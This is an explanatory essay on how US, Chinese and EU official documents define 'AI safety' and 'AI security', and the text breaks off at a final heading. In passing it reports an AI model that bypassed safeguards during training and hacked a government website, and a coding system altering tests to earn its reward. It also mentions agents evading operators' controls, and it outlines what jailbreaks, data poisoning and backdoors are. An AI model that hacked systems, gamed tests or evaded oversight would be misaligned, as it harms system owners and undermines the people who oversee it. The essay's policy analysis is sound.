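# What "AI safety" and "AI security" mean in US, Chinese and EU official documents

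## Safety, security and the official bodies that define them

Governments use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" to describe the harms from artificial intelligence (AI) that they want to prevent. The United States, China and the European Union use both terms in laws, standards, frameworks and speeches, but they mean different things by them. Depending on the document, "safe" AI can mean a medical device that does not malfunction or a chatbot that gives no politically forbidden answers.

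Engineers use an older and simpler distinction, in which safety means protection from unintended harm, such as accidents and malfunctions, and security means protection from deliberate acts, such as attack, theft or misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line can garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again, and if his result differs, he knows that the message or the checksum was corrupted on the way. The checksum is useless against an attacker who rewrites the message, because the attacker can compute a new checksum for the altered version. To detect that, Bob needs Alice to attach a code that depends on a secret key. The message is corrupted in both cases, but protecting it from deliberate changes takes a different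 tool than protecting it from noise.

The same paper applies the contrast to AI. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but still let a hacker take over its controls remotely. A medical system may harm patients because of a bias it learned from its data, even if it keeps every intruder out.

The two kinds of harm also call for different tests. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers can often estimate the rate of accidents from past data. These estimates don't hold for attacks, because a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who has found it and can control what triggers it. Security engineers therefore plan for the worst case. Older industries also separate safety from security. Governments negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security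 separately, for example. In AI, the US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that excluded research on defence against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that research.

### Where the contrast fails

Even researchers who want to keep "safety" and "security" apart draw the line in different places. Lin and colleagues sort harms by whether they are intentional. Qi and colleagues sort mainly by what needs protection: safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from attackers. The two tests usually give the same answer, but in some cases they give different answers or neither gives a clear one.

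Jailbroken models are hard to classify as a safety problem or a security problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break the rules its developer trained into it, for example by explaining how to build a bomb. Critics of jailbreak research say these explanations are too naive and impractical to create a real safety hazard. Qi and colleagues answer that a system should keep refusing under attack, so its failure to do so is a security failure even if nobody is harmed. The user's intent does not settle the classification either, because many people jailbreak chatbots out of curiosity or for amusement, and it seems odd to class them with criminals and spies.

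Data poisoning raises a different difficulty because it can involve both security and safety. An attacker slips false examples into a model's training data, and much later the model gives a wrong answer to a user who means no harm. To that user, the error looks just like the result of careless data collection. Qi and colleagues treat such cases as a chain that starts with a security failure and ends with a safety harm. That account is sensible for an engineer, but an official who must assign the case to one agency still has to choose whether to treat it as a security or a safety matter.

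An AI system can also act like an attacker itself. In September 2026 it emerged that a model made by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. For the people who run the website, this was a break-in. But the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. If no person intended the attack, it counts as a safety problem under their test of intention.

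Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise without malice, because developers train a system on a goal they can measure, and that goal may leave out something they care about. For example, a coding system rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to alter the tests.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of a state testing body, lists some abilities that might lead to this, including deceiving human operators and replicating without human help. Misalignment is one possible cause, but a misaligned system is still under control if its operators can switch it off.

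Officials often ignore the engineers' distinction between safety and security. In that same document, the UK government defined AI safety as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", which includes much of what an engineer would call security. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats malicious use as a safety issue. Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both ideas. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have their own definitions.

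### Three senses of "security"

In its narrowest sense, "security" means protecting an AI system's data, operation and weights (the numbers set during training that define the model). The UK's 2023 definition of AI security uses this sense and covers attacks that disrupt, damage or steal from AI systems, or leak information about them.

A second sense is the protection of people from misuse of AI, such as when a criminal uses a system that works perfectly for fraud or for help with a weapon. This sense fits poorly with the definitions proposed by Lin and colleagues, who define AI safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. If a fraudster asks a model without safeguards for a convincing fake bank letter and gets one, he intends the harm but has not attacked the system, so the case falls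 under neither definition. Reading "unintended" as "unintended by the developer" would bring it under safety, but would also make most deliberate misuse a safety problem, so the definitions would no longer separate accidents from deliberate harm.

National security is a separate concept that covers the state's armed forces, institutions and critical infrastructure, and often its lead over rivals. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national security priority. In this sense, faster development can itself count as a security gain, whereas an official worried about misuse may want a slower release.

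A single event can fall under all of these senses, as when a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and uses the model to attack hospitals. If the developer instead publishes the weights, nobody has breached the system, but misuse becomes easier because users can run the model without the developer monitoring them and can try to train away its refusals.

### Three questions for any definition

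Neither word has a fixed meaning, so it is more useful to ask what the issuer of each official definition wants to protect, from what source of harm, and who decides whether the protection is enough. The engineers' distinction between the two words concerns only the source of harm.

In its 2023 text, the UK government sought to protect everyone, from individuals to whole nations, against any harm that AI might cause. But it gave its institute no decision-making power. The institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would take no responsibility for release decisions, which stayed with the companies, subject to any other applicable law.

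By contrast, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a draft from the same autumn by China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, lists 31 risks in training data and output. Some, such as biased algorithms and breaches of copyright, are familiar everywhere, while others concern content that Chinese law prohibits. A provider must blacklist any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information". The harm lies in the content, regardless of whether an accident or an attacker put it there. The provider runs the assessment or hires someone to do so, and must give the results to the oversight authority when it files for permission to launch.

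### The issuing bodies and the force of their documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the main source of technical definitions in the United States. It is an agency of the Department of Commerce that writes standards and guidelines but does not regulate AI companies. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests advanced models. It appears in more recent reports, such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

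In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the regulation of generative AI, and TC260 drafts standards and frameworks under the CAC's guidance. In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then adopt. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems.

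These bodies issue documents of very unequal weight. The table ranks them roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Kind of document | Example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The EU's AI Act; China's Cybersecurity Law | Binds companies and authorities |
| Regulation under a statute | China's Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binds companies within the limits of the statute |
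| Executive order | The US order of September 2026 on the term "Super Intelligence" | Binds federal agencies |
| Mandatory standard | Chinese national standards with the prefix GB | Binds companies on technical points |
| Recommended standard | Chinese national standards with the prefix GB/T | Binds nobody, unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes it a condition |
| Voluntary framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework | Binds nobody; organisations may adopt it |
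| Speech | A minister's address at a summit | None |

The labels can be misleading. The AI Act belongs in the top row even though it is called a "regulation", because an EU regulation is an act that applies directly in every member state. A US executive order has high authority within the government but affects companies mostly through the actions agencies take in response. A mandatory standard may matter more to an engineer in China than any executive order does to one in the US.

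The order of 29 September 2026 shows that a president can use an order to change agencies' wording but not statutes. In the full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the same coverage as the existing statutory definition of AI and asks an adviser to propose legislative language within 60 days. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) had its current title by 30 September, a day after the order, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed on it kept its old name.

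A document can also carry more force than the table suggests. The TC260 draft is only a technical document, which ranks well below a statute, but TC260 wrote it to support the Interim Measures, and it requires providers to assess their services against every item before filing. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has little choice but to follow it.

A voluntary framework and a statute therefore cannot be compared as equals, even where their wording agrees. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompany new models. It finds strong overlap in the concern that users learn too little about AI systems. The American evidence includes NIST's voluntary framework, which companies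 may ignore. The Chinese evidence includes TC260-003, the final version of the *Basic Safety Requirements*, and a Chinese provider that ignores it puts its filing at risk. A shared concern is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to find topics the two governments could discuss, but it does not mean that companies in both countries have the same duty.

### The British change of name

Governments choose speeches and names carefully, although neither has legal force. One example is the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023. The plan for the institute listed four areas for early tests: capabilities that could help malicious actors, effects on society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

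On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a new team on criminal misuse and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

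Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed tests for bias and discrimination as a separate category. It is better supported for dangerous capabilities, which were on the list from the start. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, saw a larger change, arguing in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that the government was shifting its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. The press release only partly supports that reading, since it described the work with the defence laboratory as an assessment of risks.

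Loss of control remained part of the institute's remit after the change. In his statement, Kyle said risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and he called the institute critical to dealing with that possibility. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that in November 2026 the institute wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though it said it was highly uncertain. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presented the matter as one of "AI safety". Anyone who inferred the institute's remit from its name, using the engineers' distinction between safety and security, would have missed deliberate misuse in 2023 and loss of control in 2026.

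## The United States: from an AI Safety Institute to a Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The fullest American definitions of safe and secure AI are in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST published it in January 2023, before the creation of the AI Safety Institute, which was meant to test for both safety and security. The framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other five cover validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness.

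NIST defines a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. It took the wording from an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 5723. The definition lists what to protect but does not specify the source of harm, so an insulin pump that kills a patient is unsafe whether its software failed or someone hacked it. However, the definition covers only the defined conditions, so an organisation that limits them to normal use can call a system safe without considering how it behaves under attack.

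In the same framework, a secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected events or changes in its surroundings, or at least fails gracefully. NIST's examples of security problems include poisoned training data and stolen models.

These definitions can cover the fraudster who asks a model for a fake bank letter, a case that fell outside both of Lin and colleagues' definitions. He has authorised access and the system works, so security is not breached. But the letter endangers somebody's property, so it is a safety matter if the defined conditions include dishonest users. Discrimination belongs under fairness, so a lending model that rejects applicants because of their race could still be "safe" in NIST's sense.

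### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, combining two properties that NIST had separated. Under this principle, Biden asked for reliable tests before release and for action on dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Other principles covered workers, civil rights and privacy. The order defined more than thirty terms, including "watermarking" and "AI red-teaming" (having testers try to make a system misbehave), but did not define "safety" or "security".

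In one part of the order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and red-team test results to the government. These were models that might help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks or evade human control. The requirement did not give the government power to stop a model's release.

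The US AI Safety Institute was announced at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November, two days after the order, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). A consortium of outside organisations was to support the institute, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the consortium would help ensure that AI systems were "safe and trustworthy". She spoke of "protecting safety and privacy", which suggests that she thought of the two as separate, as they are in the framework.

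The consortium's first tasks were broad. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* lists guidelines for red-teaming, capability evaluations, risk management, safety and security, and watermarking synthetic content. Watermarks help the public tell which pictures are real and have little to do with weapons. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, emphasized them when she described her plans in March 2024, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The institute's May 2024 strategy extended AI safety to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

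That was wider than NIST's definition of "safe" because it also covered rights, and it included much that an engineer would call security. The institute tested models with their developers' consent and, like its British counterpart, did not license them. OpenAI and Anthropic both agreed to work with it.

### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Its stated policy, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The policy does not list safety as an aim, although one could argue that human flourishing requires protection from harm by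 AI systems.

The new order defines only "artificial intelligence", using the definition in an existing statute. It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and it gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan. NIST's 2023 framework remained in place because it had never depended on Biden's order. The institute also remained, and kept its name for another four months.

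### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

The Commerce Department announced the new name in a short press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which calls CAISI "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. The release uses "safety" only as part of the institute's old name, but it uses "security" and related words throughout, in several senses.

Lutnick began with AI's promise for "economic and national security", and then complained, without giving an example, that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security". The complaint fits the institute badly, because it had no power to regulate or censor anyone. He then made national security the new standard, saying that CAISI would enhance American innovation while ensuring that commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards", but he did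 not set out those standards.

CAISI's six tasks include writing guidelines that "measure and improve the security of AI systems" and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Security here has a narrow technical sense, close to NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic. The tasks include nothing comparable for NIST's "safe" characteristic.

The next task, the core of the testing work, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is not exhaustive, but "demonstrable" seems meant to limit what can be added, presumably by excluding harms that critics consider speculative. The release gives no test for when a risk has been demonstrated. A laboratory test might show, for example, that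 a model helps a novice with one step of making a toxin. Whether that demonstrates a risk to the country depends on how hard the remaining steps are.

CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. These assessments concern relative strength, so CAISI would still need to make them even if an American model made no mistakes and resisted every attack, because a Chinese model could still be better.

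A separate item covers security vulnerabilities, backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, and "malign foreign influence" through their use. CAISI has since evaluated several Chinese models. The part on influence concerns what a model tells its users as well as whether it works, but it applies only to foreign systems. It would not cover an American company's chatbot that slanted its answers in favour of the company's owner.

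The fifth task is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The last task is diplomatic and makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose products it tests. CAISI is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

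The list omits watermarks, privacy, individual rights and harm to the public. The centre can still work on them, but a small office with six assigned tasks is unlikely to add others. It kept the institute's voluntary agreements, testing of advanced models, guidelines and place within NIST.

### The AI Action Plan

*America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January, appeared in July 2025. It told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework's definitions of "safe" and "secure and resilient" include none of these topics, so NIST could remove all the references without changing either definition. The removals have more effect on what the framework says about fairness and harm to society.

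Bias remained an official concern, but the worry was now that developers might build their politics into a system, rather than that the system might treat some groups of people worse than others. In the same month Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), keeps federal agencies from using models that include "ideological biases or social agendas".

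The plan also gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models (the most capable ones) for national security risks. It called for research into how AI systems reach their results and how people can keep control of them, and for the federal government to prepare for AI incidents. This last instruction mattered for the meaning of safety, because an agency that prepares for incidents has to consider accidents.

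### The consortium drops "safety"

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year longer than the institute did. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had more than 280 founding organisations, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology.

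The consortium's statement of purpose allows an unusually exact comparison, because NIST reused the same sentence three times. In each version the members develop a measurement science with "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". Only the end of the sentence changes:

| Date | What the techniques and metrics are to promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
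| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The first wording comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, the second from the NIST (2026) notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the third from a NIST page inviting new members. On that page, NIST asks applicants for expertise in at least one of eleven areas, which include "Super Intelligence security vulnerabilities" but make no mention of safety.

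The task groups changed less than the sentence did. NIST restarted the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security, and another group studies how to assess AI's risks and impacts. A third has "Bias Effects" in its name and works on misinformation, one of the subjects that the Action Plan called for removing from the risk framework. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to let analysts use language models with confidence. Misinformation is thus treated as a danger to the quality of intelligence reports, rather than to the public as in the 2023 texts.

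### The June order and the White House Accord

Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the White House's text, the policy is to harden government and private information systems "against external threats", protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and cultivate the country's own AI capabilities. Each aim protects something from outsiders or strengthens the country against them. The order also provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the machine-written summary in *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the result as a voluntary regime under which the government examines frontier models before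 their release.

The word "safety" came back in September. On the 29th Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main passages. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

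1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and "alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
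4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agree to meet and set standards that "improve the safety of their systems", and they want "a safe future for everyone". They do not define safety, but they come closest when they ask for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". This would not work as a definition, because it would count a model that a company deliberately built to help with attacks as safe and a chatbot that misspells a name as unsafe.

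The three named areas match those in Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks. The clause on unintended hacking is new and would cover a case like the break-in at the Australian government's health statistics website.

Enforcement of the accord is weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and until the signatories agree on standards, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model without either breaking the accord. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

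### New names in autumn 2026

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434 on the term "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, puts the deadline for drafting a statutory definition in late November. The order does not require anyone to publish the draft. The definition would determine which technologies the law covers, and a system could meet it whether it is safe or dangerous.

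Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* also lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. Trump tasked the Force with keeping America ahead in the technology. Its report on risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. The announcement did not define what counts as a risk, and the report may be the first federal text of Trump's second term that has to do so.

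CAISI took its present name in the same season. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still includes the phrase "demonstrable risks" and the defence of American technology against foreign regulation.

It is uncertain how much of this the centre can carry out. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent head, an allocation of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's) and no recent research to show. In August, Congress had begun to ask why the centre no longer published its findings on how safely certain AI systems performed. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials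 to report informally to a White House office.

The complaint about publications applies more to the model evaluations than to the guidance. In the autumn, the centre issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, act without instruction to get around their operators' controls.

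NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, goes further in the same direction. It distinguishes cyber attacks on AI systems from harm through "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate parts of its guidance for the two. This is nearly the old division into security and safety, except that misuse is now in the second group and neither group is called "safety".

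### A new goal or a new label

Observers disagreed from the start about what the change of June 2025 meant. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece a month later, saw a choice between a vision of AI governance that stressed long-term risks and public accountability and one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first. He thought the new name marked a shift from the first to the second. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed the attention to vulnerabilities and model evaluation as a sign that the administration wanted both innovation and security. He worried about whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority.

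The tasks before and after are better evidence than the name.

| Area of work | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced models | By voluntary agreement with developers | The same |
| Help with cyber attacks and weapons | One group of risks among several | The named priority |
| Guidelines | Safety and security, red-teaming, watermarks | Security of AI systems |
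| Individual rights and privacy | Within the stated purpose | Not mentioned |
| Adversaries' systems and the AI race | Not a stated task | Two of the six tasks |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with allied governments | Resistance to foreign regulation, "dominance" in standards |

The first two rows support Carson's view. The old institute's tests already focused on dangerous capabilities. NIST still lists a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute among its AI work. The two bodies ran such tests in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and looked mainly at biology, hacking and software development. Their successors do similar work. CAISI extended the agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated the earlier ones to fit Lutnick's directions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*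 (2026).

The changes in the lower rows are hard to explain as mere relabelling. The later renamings changed little besides the name. When CAISI became CAISSI, its list of tasks stayed the same apart from the adjective. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in line with Trump's order, it kept every programme, contract and partnership. The June 2025 change, however, added two tasks about foreign rivals and one about foreign regulators, and dropped rights and watermarks. The institute's international work had some commercial motives before then. Nextgov notes that it had talked with allies about a level playing field for companies, though that is a different objective from "dominance".

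The goal did change, but the reasons for testing changed more than the tests themselves. A tester who measures whether a model can help make a nerve agent does the same work under either name. The change affects which results get attention and which questions nobody is assigned to ask. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, made a related criticism to the Associated Press. In his view, the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy, and this obscures concerns about consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

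Carvao's version also needs correcting, because of events he could not have foreseen in July 2025. The accord and the incident guidance renewed interest in what AI systems do without anyone intending it, which Lutnick's six tasks addressed only in relation to foreign systems. The Associated Press links the accord to alarming reports of AI systems that escaped their makers' control. Events seem to have restored part of the older meaning of "safety" while officials were still moving away from the word.

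### The three questions in 2023 and 2026

In the federal texts of 2023, NIST's definition of "safe" covered life, health, property and the environment, and Biden's order and the institute's strategy added national security and individual rights. By late 2026, the government aimed to protect national security, American computer systems and intellectual property, and the country's lead in AI. Ordinary people still benefit if this prevents the release of a pathogen. But CAISI's tasks do not include protecting people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, whom the 2023 texts covered. They would have to look for help in other laws.

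The two periods are closer on sources of harm. The 2023 texts included accidents, attacks, misuse and social effects such as bias. The June 2025 texts emphasized hostile people and states. The autumn 2026 texts added models that exceed their instructions, whether made in America or abroad. The main category that has not returned is harm to society from systems that work as designed, for example through realistic fake pictures.

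Companies judged whether their own models were protected enough in both 2023 and 2026, and this part of US policy has changed least. Biden could require developers to report their tests but not to wait for approval. Trump removed the reporting requirement, and the arrangements of June and September 2026 are voluntary. The accord adds an auditor and a board committee, which provides more outside scrutiny than the 2023 framework did. But the company picks the auditor, and the administration has not said how it will check whether the six signatories comply.

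## Anquan: one Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means being out of danger, whether from an accident or an enemy. A safety belt is an "*anquan* belt" in Chinese, and the UN Security Council is the "*anquan* council". English speakers choose between "safety" and "security" by habit in such cases, but a translator from Chinese has to use the context to choose.

*Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic study of English, German and Chinese, distinguishes two senses of *anquan* and separately examines its use in international relations and public security. It finds that words for safety and security differ between languages more than many people would expect.

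The word has an especially wide range of meanings in writing about AI. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, notes in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that it can refer to extreme risks from advanced AI, the cybersecurity of models, or the control of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where he cannot tell which sense is meant.

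### Compounds and companion words

Chinese writers usually narrow the meaning by joining *anquan* to another word.

| Chinese term | Word for word | Usual English | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gongneng anquan* (功能安全) | function *anquan* | Functional safety | Failures of control systems, such as brakes |
| *anquan shengchan* (安全生产) | *anquan* production | Production safety or work safety | Accidents in factories and mines |
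| *wangluo anquan* (网络安全) | network *anquan* | Cybersecurity | Attacks and intrusions, but also accidents |
| *shengwu anquan* (生物安全) | biology *anquan* | Biosafety or biosecurity | Laboratory accidents, epidemics, deliberate misuse |
| *guojia anquan* (国家安全) | state *anquan* | National security | Threats to the state and its major interests |

These compounds name a field or a thing to protect, which often makes the source of harm clear. Functional safety, for example, is about malfunctions. But some compounds are broader. China's Cybersecurity Law explicitly includes accidents in its definition of *wangluo anquan*. In 2024, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) published an English version of a major policy decision that translated *shengwu anquan* as "biosafety and biosecurity".

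Chinese also has a word, *anbao* (安保), for guarding something against deliberate acts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese texts use *anquan* for nuclear safety and *anbao* for nuclear security. The Chinese government does not always make this distinction. It used *anquan* in its name for the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016.

The words used alongside *anquan* can be a poor guide to its meaning. Senior Party leaders have long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in Sheehan's translation. He concludes from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, although "controllable" could be read as a reference to loss of control. An older paper by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, supports his reading. In the excerpts translated in DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security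 White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019), CAICT wanted "secure and controllable" development of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to end a "stranglehold" on Chinese industry and make it less dependent on foreign suppliers.

"Controllable" can also describe how a system behaves. A 2024 article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for the "safety and controllability" of general-purpose large models and for research into frontier safety technology. A foreign reader has to work out whether "controllable" means under China's control or under human control. Some official texts make the meaning explicit. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, for example, called for AI that "always remains under human control".

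### One standard with two English titles

TC260 proposed China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation in May 2026 titled "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services".

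CSET says in a translator's note that it translates *anquan* as "safety" in most places because the text is mainly about accidents or unforeseen problems, rather than "deliberate abuse or sabotage". It gave the same reason in 2023, when it translated TC260's first draft.

The reason is only partly convincing. Like the 2023 draft, the standard restricts prohibited content in training data, which people usually write on purpose, but not to sabotage a model. "Safety" is still the better choice, because most of the rules concern what goes into a model and what comes out, rather than protecting it from intruders.

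CSET uses both words for *anquan*. In its translation of the standard, providers carry out "security audits" of their code, and the people who label training data must recognise "safety and security risks". One sentence of the introduction names two companion standards, and CSET translates one title as "Safety Specifications" and the other as "Security Specifications", though both Chinese titles end in *anquan guifan* (安全规范). CSET may have chosen "security" for the second because "data" comes directly before *anquan* in that title, and "data security" is a fixed expression in English. Yet CSET titled its translation of a draft of that second standard *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

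Translating anquan as "safety" or "security" changes how readers would understand the scope of GB/T 45654. In CSET's translation, the standard covers "training data safety, model safety, and safety measures". The standard's own English title uses "security", which would make the scope training data security, model security, and security measures. An engineer abroad who read the "security" version would expect rules against theft of the data and the model's weights, and might pass the document to the company's information-security team. With "safety", the same engineer would expect rules against dangerous output, such as bad medical advice.

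Both readers would find some of what they expected. The standard requires providers to look for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker can use to make a model misbehave, and to check samples of the model's output. But according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, the first risk on the standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values", which neither translation would lead a reader to expect.

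### "Safety" and "security" in the Framework's title

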